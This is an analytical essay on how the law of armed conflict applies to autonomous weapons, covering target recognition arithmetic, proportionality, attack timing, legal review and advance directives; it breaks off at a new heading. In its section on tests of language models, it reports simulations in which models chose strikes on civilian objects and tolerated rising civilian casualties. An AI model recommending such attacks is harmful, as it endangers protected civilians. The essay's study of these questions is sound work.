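A person can do nearly all the evaluation of an enemy warship before the weapon leaves port, because such a ship is a military objective by nature. The main remaining task is to recognise the ship. The ICRC considers a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship. But a signature can identify a class of ship without revealing whose it is, so the commander has to know which navies are in the area. The radar vehicle raises the same problem on land, where both armies may own the same model and the weapon could confuse it with many more objects.

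A bridge is easy to recognise because it does not move and appears on maps, but recognising it does not establish its legal status. The ICRC gives the example of a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, which is a military objective by purpose, meaning its intended future use. Somebody has to work out what the enemy intends, and the ICRC considers the clues too varied and dependent on context to fit into a target profile. It has a similar concern about utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A camera system might count soldiers boarding a bus, but it would also have to detect them getting off, since the bus may then no longer be a military objective.

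In *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for the British organisation Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. The ICRC gives the harder example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected from attack. If he is helping the other side, the theft can look identical, but he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses that protection while he does so.

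A sentry who watches the theft cannot see the motive either, but he may know the man, or shout at him and see what he does. If he is still in doubt, he must presume that the man is a civilian, and software could follow the same presumption by holding fire. So part of the difficulty comes from what the law requires of anyone who wants to shoot. Heller accepts that some decisions about civilians who may be taking part in hostilities need human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

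Heller and the ICRC disagree most sharply about surrender. Heller argues that a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, so detecting a surrender means classifying what is visible. The ICRC answers that states have never agreed on one way of surrendering. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down his weapon and one preparing to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings.

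Heller's argument is stronger where the surrender is clear. Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and better sensors may eventually distinguish the two movements. But the Protocol also protects soldiers left defenceless by wounds or unconsciousness, who do not have to express anything. One may lie still, another may gesture incoherently in pain, and another may stumble towards the enemy line to look for a medic. Nobody can list in advance everything a badly wounded soldier might do, so software trained on gestures of surrender would fail to recognise many of the people the Protocol protects.

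### The same detector in two places

Even when software only has to recognise a radar, the result depends on where the commander sends it. Suppose the enemy in the earlier case keeps its radars switched off, so the commander uses munitions that recognise the radar vehicles by their shape. In this example, which again uses invented figures, the detector flags 95% of the radars it scans and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. The commander can send the munitions to a busy area or a quiet one.

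| | Busy area | Quiet area |
|---|---|---|
| Radars | 5 | 5 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (95% of radars) | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| False alarms (1% of other vehicles) | 4.95 | 0.2 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4.75 ÷ 9.70 = 49% | 4.75 ÷ 4.95 = 96% |

In the busy area, slightly more than half of the vehicles the detector identifies as radars are something else. It makes few mistakes per vehicle, but other vehicles outnumber radars 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces as many false alarms as there are radars. If all six munitions struck, about three would hit something other than a radar. In the quiet area, the same detector's identifications are correct 24 times out of 25.

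To reach 96% in the busy area, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.04%, a 25-fold improvement. The commander can get the same result by choosing a different area, or perhaps by attacking when the road is empty. Her choice of place is therefore part of the legal judgement, and she cannot make it by reading the manufacturer's test results. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The arithmetic supports this criticism, which applies equally to a supplier who advertises a single accuracy figure.

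Software can make an alarm more likely to be correct by requiring two sensors to agree before a strike. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the pair would flag about 4.5 radars and 0.05 other vehicles in the busy area. About 99% of alarms would then be correct, but the pair would miss one radar in ten. Independence is hard to achieve, however. A mobile crane with its arm folded may look like a radar to both a camera and a laser scanner, in which case the second check adds very little.

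The 1% is also an average, so it may not hold everywhere. If most of the false alarms come from mobile cranes, the detector will do far worse near a building site. Bo makes the general point, in a passage Heller quotes, that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not show how a model will perform in new circumstances. Heller replies that no army can train its soldiers for every circumstance either. He is right, and the same arithmetic about rare targets applies to a sentry with binoculars.

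The law sets no probability threshold for verifying a target. Few officers would defend a strike with only a 49% probability that the target was correctly identified. A 96% probability does not automatically make a strike lawful, because the commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, and checking images from a passing drone might have caught the remaining errors. Recognising a target therefore also requires someone to evaluate what error rate is acceptable in that attack.

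These numbers also give armed forces a reason to empty an area before they use autonomous weapons there. The ICRC wants to confine the weapons to places without civilians. Brehm warns that evacuation can shift the burden of proof, because anyone still in the zone may have to show that he is not a target, whereas the law requires the attacker to establish that he is one. A commander who has ordered an evacuation may also assume that only 20 other vehicles remain, when the area is still busy because most families had no fuel to leave.

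### Why proportionality resists a formula

Someone who wanted to program the rule on proportionality might begin with an inequality. An attack is unlawful if

*H > k × A*

where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the anticipated military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Software can do a good deal of the work on *H*. It can combine the size of the warhead with the type of building and the number of people who are usually inside at that hour.

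But *H* already combines harms that have no common unit: deaths, injuries, ruined homes and foreseeable later effects such as a hospital losing its water supply. Uncertainty is another problem, because a strike that is certain to kill three civilians has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 1% chance of killing 300. The programmer has to decide whether to treat the two strikes alike, because the Protocol has no rule on this.

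Military advantage is even harder to quantify. A commander might count the enemy equipment destroyed, the hours gained, or the lives saved among her own troops. Even if she settled on one scale, she could not determine *k* by observing the battlefield. An analyst could infer a value from past attacks, but only by assuming that the people who ordered them judged the balance correctly.

The advantage also depends on the wider operation. If the air raid can get through only once three radars are gone, destroying one achieves almost nothing while the other two remain. The ICRC allows such strikes to be valued together only within a finite attack with defined limits. If headquarters then cancels the raid because of fog, the advantage of destroying a radar collapses within a minute, although nothing the munition's sensors measure has changed.

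Lawyers have no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so they refer to the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used this test in 2000. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values to harm and advantage. The test sets an outer limit, so two commanders can reach opposite decisions and both stay within the law, and programmers cannot get a target number from it.

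Military staffs estimate civilian harm with computer models, and American doctrine has used a non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts this value to measure how much civilian harm language models tolerate in simulated wars. If officers already compare an estimate with a threshold, an advocate of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a machine should not make the same comparison, more quickly and without anger.

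Estimates of civilian deaths help commanders comply with the law. They make it harder for a commander to claim that she did not foresee the harm, and they let her compare warheads or times of day and choose the least harmful. The casualty threshold determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. If the threshold is ten expected deaths, a strike on a single supply lorry that would probably kill four civilians falls below it, but most lawyers would call that strike excessive. A strike on the headquarters directing a major offensive might kill twelve civilians and still be lawful. A weapon that fired only when the estimate was below ten would wrongly attack the lorry and might wrongly spare the headquarters.

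Planners could narrow the gap with a table that sets a separate threshold for each type of target, such as zero for a lorry and fifteen for a headquarters. Applying the table would be a serious use of software, and more disciplined than leaving everything to instinct during a battle. But like any value judgement made in advance, the table can fail in cases the planners did not foresee, such as a lorry carrying the fuel for the next day's attack.

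### Legal rules as program code

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known attempt to program the law into a weapon. In the late 2000s he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would sit between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The governor would check each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire), and block any attack that violated one.

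Arkin's governor could apply the law only after something else had supplied the legal conclusions. "Do not fire on a hospital" is easy to write as code, and the idea is attractive partly because engineers and lawyers can inspect such rules line by line. But applying that rule requires establishing whether the building is a hospital, and whether enemy troops are using it in a way that removes its protection. Applying a rule against excessive harm requires a judgement about whether the harm is excessive. Article 36's note calls the governor a prime example of an "imaginary techno-fix", a solution that someone places in the future to make present difficulties go away. That criticism is fair about the inputs but a little harsh on Arkin, who did describe how the check would run.

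A much newer proposal avoids some of this by programming something narrower. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture for AI agents in general. The paper deals mostly with commercial concerns, but its definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. Under the proposal, a registry would list each system and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. The system would carry "smart legal instruments", machine-readable documents that set out its authority, and software would check each act against them when the system acts. An instrument could also refer to the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Revoking the authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

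For military use, Blycha and colleagues discuss an accountable officer and a mission plan in the form of such an instrument. In the radar case, the plan would contain the boundary, the two hours, the six strikes and the type of radar. A seventh strike or a strike in the 121st minute would fail the check. Computers enforce such limits well, and a record of every check would help an investigator.

The scheme distinguishes deterministic clauses, which a computer can apply mechanically, from clauses that need semantic evaluation, which depends on what words mean. A two-hour limit is deterministic, but a clause forbidding excessive civilian harm needs semantic evaluation, and the architecture has no special way to supply the missing value of *k*. It mainly offers a way to trace an act back to the person who authorised it, which is what Blycha and colleagues set out to provide. They list defence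 use among the architecture's limits and empirical validation among its open questions.

### Tests of language models

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, might seem better suited than Arkin's rules to open-ended standards, because they can read a description of a situation in ordinary prose and write out legal reasons. Militaries use them mostly in decision-support systems for planners, so the tests are more informative about advice to officers than about software inside a munition.

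The models do best when the request is plainly unlawful. In an experiment described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for help with violations such as attacks on civilians or the use of prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. However, the prompts stated the violation openly, so a model that refused to help bomb a school might still be unable to tell whether the school had become an ammunition store.

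*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In the legal part, a tactically sensible attack conflicted with a legal constraint, such as one arising from the presence of human shields, a cultural site, or infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. Experts in military law annotated each scenario. The compliance score is the number of lawful recommendations divided by the number of times a constraint applied, and a separate score measures how many of the constraints the model identified.

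Li and colleagues report that the leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, while small models suited to equipment in the field had violation rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell steeply when the researchers compressed the models or withheld information about the situation. Telling models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. The poor results for small models are a problem for autonomous weapons, because a munition that cannot rely on a radio link has to carry its software, and small models fit most easily.

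A model that always recommended holding fire would never break the law, so the compliance score means little without the separate score that Li and colleagues give for tactical quality. The answers also depend on the experts who annotated the scenarios. This is not a problem for clear cases, such as an attack on a hospital full of patients, but it can be for close questions of proportionality.

Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 play states in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions turn by turn. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average value for tolerated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a model that seems restrained when asked a single question may become less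 so as a conflict continues.

Drinkall's figures should not be taken as evidence of what current military software would do, because newer models have replaced all three and armed forces would adapt a model before using it for planning. He presents the figures as a demonstration of the method and does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct answers. He compares the models only with one another, so the results cannot show whether officers would have attacked fewer civilian objects in the same simulations.

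A pilot test in human rights law suggests that a language model that does well on one step of a legal argument may fail almost completely on another. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) adapts the sequence that law students learn (issue, rule, application, conclusion), replacing the conclusion with proposed remedies. Human rights lawyers and other professionals annotated the scenarios. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, while scores on particular tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. These results come from a different body of law than the law of armed conflict.

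### How well people make the same judgements

These scores count against machines only if people do better. Heller (2023) accuses opponents of autonomous weapons of assuming a soldier who does not exist, one who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, feels no harmful emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. He argues that decades of psychological research show that biases, fear and physical limits badly distort human decisions, and that danger makes the distortion worse.

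Heller's later essay adds that engineers can expose a weapon to far more practice situations than a soldier could go through, and that they do not have to recreate the fear of death, which no exercise can make realistic for people. He also thinks machine biases are easier to correct than human ones. His critics Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply that systems that use AI for the whole process of attack are likely to suffer from incomplete or wrong data and to break down in unfamiliar conditions. Heller concedes that nobody knows how far the technology will advance. He expects autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers first in the air and at sea, and accepts that in dense cities this may be decades away or may never happen.

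Bo objects that the comparison lacks a human benchmark because statistics on human targeting errors are missing. Heller cites psychological experiments and extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The records matter because a bullet that misses a fighter may hit a child. But they measure only aim, and a soldier with perfect aim can still choose the wrong person or accept too much civilian harm. Heller's evidence on misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq is more relevant, and it concerns recognising targets, the task for which his case is strongest.

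The evidence on evaluation is troubling in another way. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the rule on proportionality by questioning experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, military officers from two countries, and lay people. Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team chose this rule because everyone recognises the deliberate killing of civilians as murder, whereas matters are less clear when an army attacks a legitimate target and foresees that civilians will die.

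The experts disagreed widely on how many civilian deaths an attacker may accept as a side effect. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposes approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which means judging what a person of good character would do. This standard is close to that of the reasonable commander and is just as hard to program.

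The disagreement may be systematic. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings, in which suspected terrorists are singled out and killed. Their judgements changed with facts that ought to matter, but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. In the inequality above, the experts seem to respond to *H* and *A* but use different values of *k*.

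These experts were not frightened or short of sleep, so removing fear and fatigue would not remove their disagreement. This weakens the claim that human judgement dependably protects civilians. It is at least as damaging to the claim that machines could do better, because nobody can mark a machine's answers to contested cases without choosing which experts to believe. If Li and colleagues had recruited different annotators, some of the answers counted as correct in their test might have been different.

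A machine could apply the same value of *k* to every attack, so that whether a village was attacked did not depend on which officer was on duty. This would be fairer if the value were right. If it were too high, the error would recur in every attack, and there would be no stricter officer in the chain to refuse.

### What would show that a machine assessed better

Under Heller's standard, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can prove that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would there. This is a sensible start because it does not require perfection. It is also more precise than Jensen's call for the "best protections possible", because it applies to each situation separately, and a weapon might pass at sea but fail in a town.

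To prove that software can recognise objects, testers would give it and trained crews the same sensor data from objects whose identity the testers already know. The mix of objects would have to match the intended place of use, with enough civilian vehicles and some decoys. Vehicles from a proving ground at home would be unsuitable if the lorries in that place are different. Ruling out rare errors takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that the radar detector's false alarm rate is below the 0.04% that the busy area requires, testers would need to run about 7,400 civilian vehicles past it without a single false alarm.

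Investigators could also fairly compare how well officers and software forecast civilian harm. Before a series of strikes, the officers' and the software's forecasts of civilian deaths would be recorded, and investigators would later check them against the actual deaths. To do this, the armed force would have to find out who was killed, including people inside collapsed buildings on territory it does not control.

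Testing can only partly evaluate software's legal judgements. Testers can mark an answer right or wrong when nearly all experts agree on whether an attack is lawful. When experts disagree, testers can still look for bad reasoning. An answer should not change just because a village is in another region, which Drinkall's three settings help to test, and it should become stricter if the expected deaths double and nothing else changes. Software that passed would be more consistent than the experts, but no test could show that its balance between civilian lives and military advantage was correct.

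The weapon should also have to outperform an officer who has the same sensor readings and damage estimates, not just a tired soldier with a rifle. People tend to defer to machine advice, so testers would have to measure how well the officer and the software perform together before assuming the officer would catch its mistakes.

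## How far a judgement made at activation can reach

When the commander in the radar case gives the order, none of the six munitions has selected a vehicle yet. Under the ICRC's rule that every possible strike must be lawful, she must therefore judge each one in advance, allowing for any relevant change she could reasonably foresee between activation and impact.

The person activating the weapon cannot assess each possible strike separately, because there are too many combinations of vehicle, place and time. She needs a statement that is true of all of them, such as "anything that emits these signals inside this boundary during the next two hours is an enemy radar, and destroying it will not cause excessive civilian harm." One exception makes the statement false, so if an allied army operates the same model of radar just inside the boundary, or a clinic stands beside a hill where a radar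 might park, she has to redraw the boundary, shorten the mission or use another weapon.

How much autonomy the law permits therefore depends on what a person can foresee. A commander might lawfully leave a munition active for two hours over a plain that staff have watched for a week, but not for even ten minutes over a town they know only from a map. An army with good intelligence may leave a weapon active for longer than a badly informed one. Better software helps if it makes the weapon easier to predict, but a system that handles more situations less predictably might need narrower limits.

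The ICRC states the requirement in two ways that are not quite consistent. It wants "any and all possible strikes" to comply with the law. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every weapon, because some freak event is always possible. But it asks the user to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes. The second version is workable and closer to what the law requires of other attackers, though the ICRC gives no figure for how likely an event must be before the commander has to plan for it.

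States have said little more about how long before a strike the legal assessment can be made. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2021 that most governments thought this depended on the surroundings. The faster the surroundings change, and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer to the strike the assessment has to be.

### What counts as one attack

Because the three rules govern "attacks", it matters whether six strikes are six attacks or one. The ICRC counts six attacks, all beginning at activation, but would count several simultaneous shots at the same target as one. Article 36, the British organisation, told government experts in 2015 that one attack may include several uses of force, as long as it stays limited in time and space. It feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as an attack until nobody controlled what happened within it. The United States argued in a 2019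 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, that activating a weapon might not be an attack.

| Reading | What proportionality compares | What the commander must assess at activation |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike is an attack, beginning at activation | The harm and advantage of each possible strike | Every place and moment at which a munition could strike |
| The whole operation is one attack, beginning at activation | The total expected harm and total advantage | The likely result of the operation as a whole |
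| Each strike is an attack, beginning when the weapon selects a target | The harm and advantage of that strike at that moment | What planning requires, with the rest left until a person may be unable to act |

Suppose a radar has a 5% chance of parking beside the clinic during the two hours, a strike there would kill six people, and strikes anywhere else would kill nobody. If the commander judges the operation as a whole, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which a gap in the enemy's air defences would easily outweigh. If she must judge each possible strike separately, she has to compare six deaths with the value of one radar. If six deaths would be excessive, she must not leave the munitions able to make that strike, however unlikely it is.

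Counting each strike separately may seem stricter than the law is elsewhere. A pilot who bombs a depot with a 5% chance that six civilians are hiding inside also expects 0.3 deaths, yet he does not have to judge the attack as if they were certainly there. But the radar commander knows where the clinic is and can exclude it from the area before launch. Since she gives up little by doing so, the rule on precautions requires it on either reading. The choice between the readings matters more when the enemy places its radars in villages, because she cannot exclude every place where civilians are at risk without giving up most of the targets.

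The ICRC lets her value each strike in light of the wider attack on the air defences, but she may not spread the harm from one strike over all six. If the raid can get through once five radars are gone, destroying a sixth adds almost nothing, and the value of destroying the other five cannot justify deaths at the clinic. Strikes that are not linked by a wider attack must each be proportionate on their own. Additional Protocol I and Amended Protocol II, the treaty on mines, also forbid treating several separate military objectives among civilians in a town as a single one.

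Amended Protocol II is also the ICRC's best support for its view that the attack begins at activation. Article 3(8) repeats much of the ban on indiscriminate attacks but applies it to "any placement" of a mine. A soldier who lays a mine in March has to judge then whether using it is lawful, even if no vehicle drives over it until June. Article 3(11) likewise ties the duty to warn civilians to the laying of the mine. Under Article 3(10), soldiers taking feasible precautions must consider the mine's effect on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, so the assessment covers the whole period in which something could set the mine off.

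Activating an autonomous weapon is the closest equivalent to laying a mine, though Boulanin and colleagues see a possible exception when someone activates the weapon at a distant base and it starts searching only once it reaches its search area. They also consider whether an attack begins when it directly endangers someone. That could be when the weapon starts searching, since anyone in the area might then match its target profile, or only when it selects a target.

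If the munitions need 40 minutes to reach the area, treating the attack as starting later could help civilians by obliging the commander to use that time to check her information. It would harm them if she could delay her judgement until the munitions were beyond her control. The American argument does not remove her obligations in either case, because Article 57 binds those who plan an attack, and planning comes before the attack however its start is defined.

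How far the judgement reaches also depends on when the attack ends, which might be when the weapon switches off, runs out of munitions or stops searching. If an operator changes the target profile while the munitions are circling, this may begin a new attack, which would presumably need a new assessment.

### Whether verification can be complete at activation

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disagrees with the ICRC about timing. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling out the individual target. Because the duty concerns the actual person or object the attacker will strike, he concludes that nobody can fully meet it until someone or something has identified that target. He also thinks a human cannot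 complete the proportionality assessment at activation, because proportionality arises only once an attack is directed at a military objective.

The commander could answer that she has made a conditional judgement that striking an object would be proportionate if it is a radar of this type inside this boundary. She can decide this without knowing which radar it will be, and the munition then checks whether the condition is met. Sari is right that this leaves part of the verification to the munition. For a radar, that part is mostly recognition, but for a bus that may be carrying soldiers, it would include the legal question of whether the bus is a lawful target.

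### What each limit removes

The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, and to keep such weapons away from civilians. The expert group's last report contains "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Without a binding treaty, these limits matter mainly because they can help a commander meet her existing duties.

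A limit on **target type** removes most of the doubt about whether a target will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. An enemy radar, unlike a requisitioned bus, will almost certainly still be a military objective two hours after activation. But a munition restricted to radars can still mistake something else for one and attack it, and enemy decoys or jamming can make that more likely. The ICRC therefore expects the user to know how the sensors work and how weather, darkness and countermeasures affect them.

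A limit on **area** reduces the number of things that could trigger the weapon or stand near a target. The commander's staff can inspect every airfield, clinic and weather station in 100 square kilometres, but not in a whole province. A boundary does not make everything inside it a lawful target. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target, and soldiers sometimes call such an area a "kill box". This presumption reverses the purpose of the boundary, which is to make it easier to know what an area contains.

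Capping the number of strikes puts a known limit on how far an error can spread before somebody notices, though it does not make any particular strike more likely to be lawful. If the target profile also fits airport radars, six munitions can cause at most six mistaken strikes, while a weapon that reloads might keep repeating the error. States have used a numerical cap before, in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts some weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object and able to destroy and deactivate itself.

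Keeping the weapon to places without civilians or civilian objects removes most of the uncertainty about proportionality, because there is little civilian harm left to weigh. A strike in an empty field may still cut the power to a hospital 30 km away, however, and the absence of civilians does not protect a radar crew who are trying to surrender. The commander also has to know that the place is clear of civilians and will stay clear, which is why the remaining limit, on duration, affects all the others.

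### The radar mission over time

In the radar case, suppose that events that would change the legal assessment, such as an ambulance stopping beside a radar, occur at random at an average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours. The chance that no such event occurs in *t* hours is *e*^(−0.05*t*), so the chance of at least one is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−0.05*t*)

| Hours active | Chance of at least one event |
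|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 45% |
| 24 | 70% |

The commander's judgement has a reasonable chance of still holding after two hours but will probably not hold for a day. To keep the chance of it failing below 5%, she would have to end the mission after about an hour, and to keep it below 1%, after twelve minutes. If the failure rate is proportional to the area, she could halve the area and double the time at the same risk.

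These figures give the chance that something happens that would make her want to reconsider. The chance of an unlawful strike is lower, because a munition would have to attack that radar while the ambulance was there, and the harm would have to be excessive. If each ambulance leaves after ten minutes, the chance that one is present at a given moment stays at about 0.8%, however long the mission lasts. Lasting changes are more dangerous because they accumulate. If the events are families moving into barns beside the radars and staying there, the chance that her picture of the area is wrong reaches 70% by the 24th hour.

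The formula also assumes a constant rate, so it misses differences between day and night. Suppose the rate is 0.01 an hour for eight hours of the night and 0.07 for the other sixteen hours. The average is still 0.05 and the chance over 24 hours is still 70%, but a two-hour mission carries a 2% chance at night and a 13% chance by day. A commander who knows only the average cannot tell that moving the mission from day to night would cut her risk by more than four-fifths.

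A constant rate also implies that one event has no effect on the next, which is wrong once the munitions start striking, because ambulances drive towards explosions. If the first strike raises the rate to one an hour, the chance of at least one event in the following hour is 63%. The enemy may also respond by moving its surviving radars into a village. These changes are easier to foresee than a stray ambulance because the attack causes them. The commander could, for instance, forbid strikes near an earlier impact for the rest of the mission, provided that each munition can receive the locations of the others' impacts.

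Finally, the calculation depends on an estimate of the rate. A staff that has watched the area for one quiet day has little basis for choosing 0.05 over 0.15, and at 0.15 the chance over two hours rises to 26%. The calculation helps a commander compare possible missions, but it cannot make up for what the commander does not know.

### Artillery, cruise missiles and mines

Commanders relied on advance judgement long before they had autonomous weapons. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and nobody can call it back if a child runs into the road. A cruise missile that flies 1,500 km at 900 km/h takes 100 minutes, almost as long as the radar mission. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states oppose requiring a person to be able to intervene throughout an attack, because such a rule could outlaw "fire and forget" weapons, which are missiles and other munitions that nobody can recall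 after launch.

The usual reply is that the gunner chooses the target, the time and the place, while the user of an autonomous weapon chooses none of these exactly. This is a good reply, but the delay itself adds little to it. A planner who sends a cruise missile against a bridge can find out who crosses it at that hour and who lives nearby, and can keep checking until launch. The radar commander also relies on a forecast, but hers has to cover many more places, because she needs to know the same things about everywhere a radar might stop.

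A long-range missile with a terminal seeker (a sensor that finds the target at the end of the flight) is a harder case for both arguments. Suppose a frigate fires one at an enemy warship 200 km away. At 900 km/h the missile arrives after 13 minutes, by which time a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 12 km of its last known position. That is a circle of more than 450 square kilometres, over four times the area in the radar case. If the seeker homes in on the first large ship it detects, the missile may hit a ferry.

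The captain chose the target and, to within minutes, the time, but the seeker determined what the missile would hit. This supports the objectors, because it shows that armed forces already leave part of target selection to machines. It also shows why the captain's information matters. He knew of a particular warship and could ask whether any ferries were near it. If he fired the same missile along a bearing to hit whatever warship it found, he would be using an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The Department of Defense draws a similar line by reserving the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

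The ICRC's requirement is therefore less unusual than it first appears. The captain also has to consider what else the seeker could find, even though his judgement covers only one intended target and a period of 13 minutes. As the number of possible targets, places and moments grows, the same duty becomes harder to meet.

Mines are the closest precedent, because the soldier who lays one chooses only the place. Amended Protocol II requires fences, monitoring or limits on how long some mines stay active, and these measures reduce the uncertainties that the soldier cannot resolve when he leaves. A large majority of states then concluded that such measures were not enough for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 they banned those mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The precedent therefore gives little support to autonomous weapons aimed at people.

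### Legal review and later changes to the weapon

A legal review before a weapon enters service, however thorough, cannot replace the commander's judgement about a particular attack. Reviewers under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I may do their work years before the mission, so they cannot know whether a clinic will have opened near the target or how much destroying a radar would help a planned raid. Article 82 of the Protocol separately provides for legal advisers, who help commanders apply the law to particular operations.

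Reviewers can give the commander facts and conditions, such as how often the detector mistakes a crane for a radar and whether the weapon is suitable for use over towns. She has to determine whether those conditions hold on the day. The organisation Article 36 asked how a review could ensure that forces use a weapon only as intended, since the reviewer does not judge individual attacks. It also complained that few states carry out reviews, that they disclose little and that they share no common standard.

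A review is reliable only to the extent that the weapon in the field matches the one the lawyers examined. An update to the recognition software requires a new review, though an update to the radio may not. This holds even if engineers made the software update to reduce mistakes, because a model that has stopped misidentifying cranes as radars may have started misidentifying fire engines as radars. Trials of the old model cannot establish how often the new one errs. Monthly updates could therefore require monthly trials, and if a commander plans with last month's error rate, that rate may no longer apply to her weapon.

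Learning after deployment raises a worse problem. If the weapon learns between missions, the state can freeze the software, test it and review it again. If it learns while searching for targets, it may change after it is too late for a reviewer or the commander to assess it. The commander's statement about every possible strike would then describe the weapon as it was when she released it. This is the strongest argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it does not apply to software that finished learning in the laboratory and stays fixed during the attack. Such software may still be too opaque to predict, but testers can examine the version that the weapon will use.

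Swarms can become unpredictable even if no single machine changes. The ICRC warns of emergent behaviour, which arises from the way the machines interact. Six munitions form 15 pairs that could affect one another, and 100 form 4,950. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm that she can describe only by probabilities. Probabilities alone should not disqualify a weapon, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. But gunners have firing tables based on many trials under known conditions, while a swarm's behaviour may depend on which of its members the enemy shoots down.

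A simple rule can keep a small group of munitions predictable. If the enemy destroys one munition and the other five divide up its part of the area, the commander can predict which of them might end up over the main road. But if the munitions allocate targets among themselves by a method learned in simulation, she may not be able to predict this, and testing each munition separately would not help.

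### Written instructions for the weapon

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders record their judgement before activation in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The directive would apply while people cannot usefully intervene because the system acts too fast, acts too slowly to hold their attention or has lost contact.

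The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would use simulation to slow down fast decisions and speed up long, uneventful missions, so that people could follow and examine what the system does. The directive would then set out the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for a later review.

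The directive is broader than the machine-readable mandates that Blycha and colleagues propose, because much of it concerns how people prepare. For the radar mission, the commander would have to write down why she chose two hours rather than six, and what she assumed about the clinic. An investigator could later test those reasons against what she knew. Devitt adds that the quality of a directive depends on the information behind it, so a commander who signs after a partial briefing has not made a properly informed decision.

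Devitt admits that much evidence from medicine suggests advance care directives have little effect on the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations seldom go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since people can restrict them to a few functions and they will do only what they were authorised to do. But this is also a danger, because a munition will carry out even a badly written directive exactly, whereas a doctor who sees that a directive does not fit the patient's condition can telephone the family.

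The ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. Such instructions should at least make the weapon hold fire when its readings fall outside what the commander considered, and they should specify when her judgement expires. She might want it to expire if headquarters cancels the raid or a patrol reports refugees on the road. But a munition that has lost its radio link cannot receive news of either event, so its instructions can depend only on its clock and sensors.

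## What a supervisor needs in order to override a weapon

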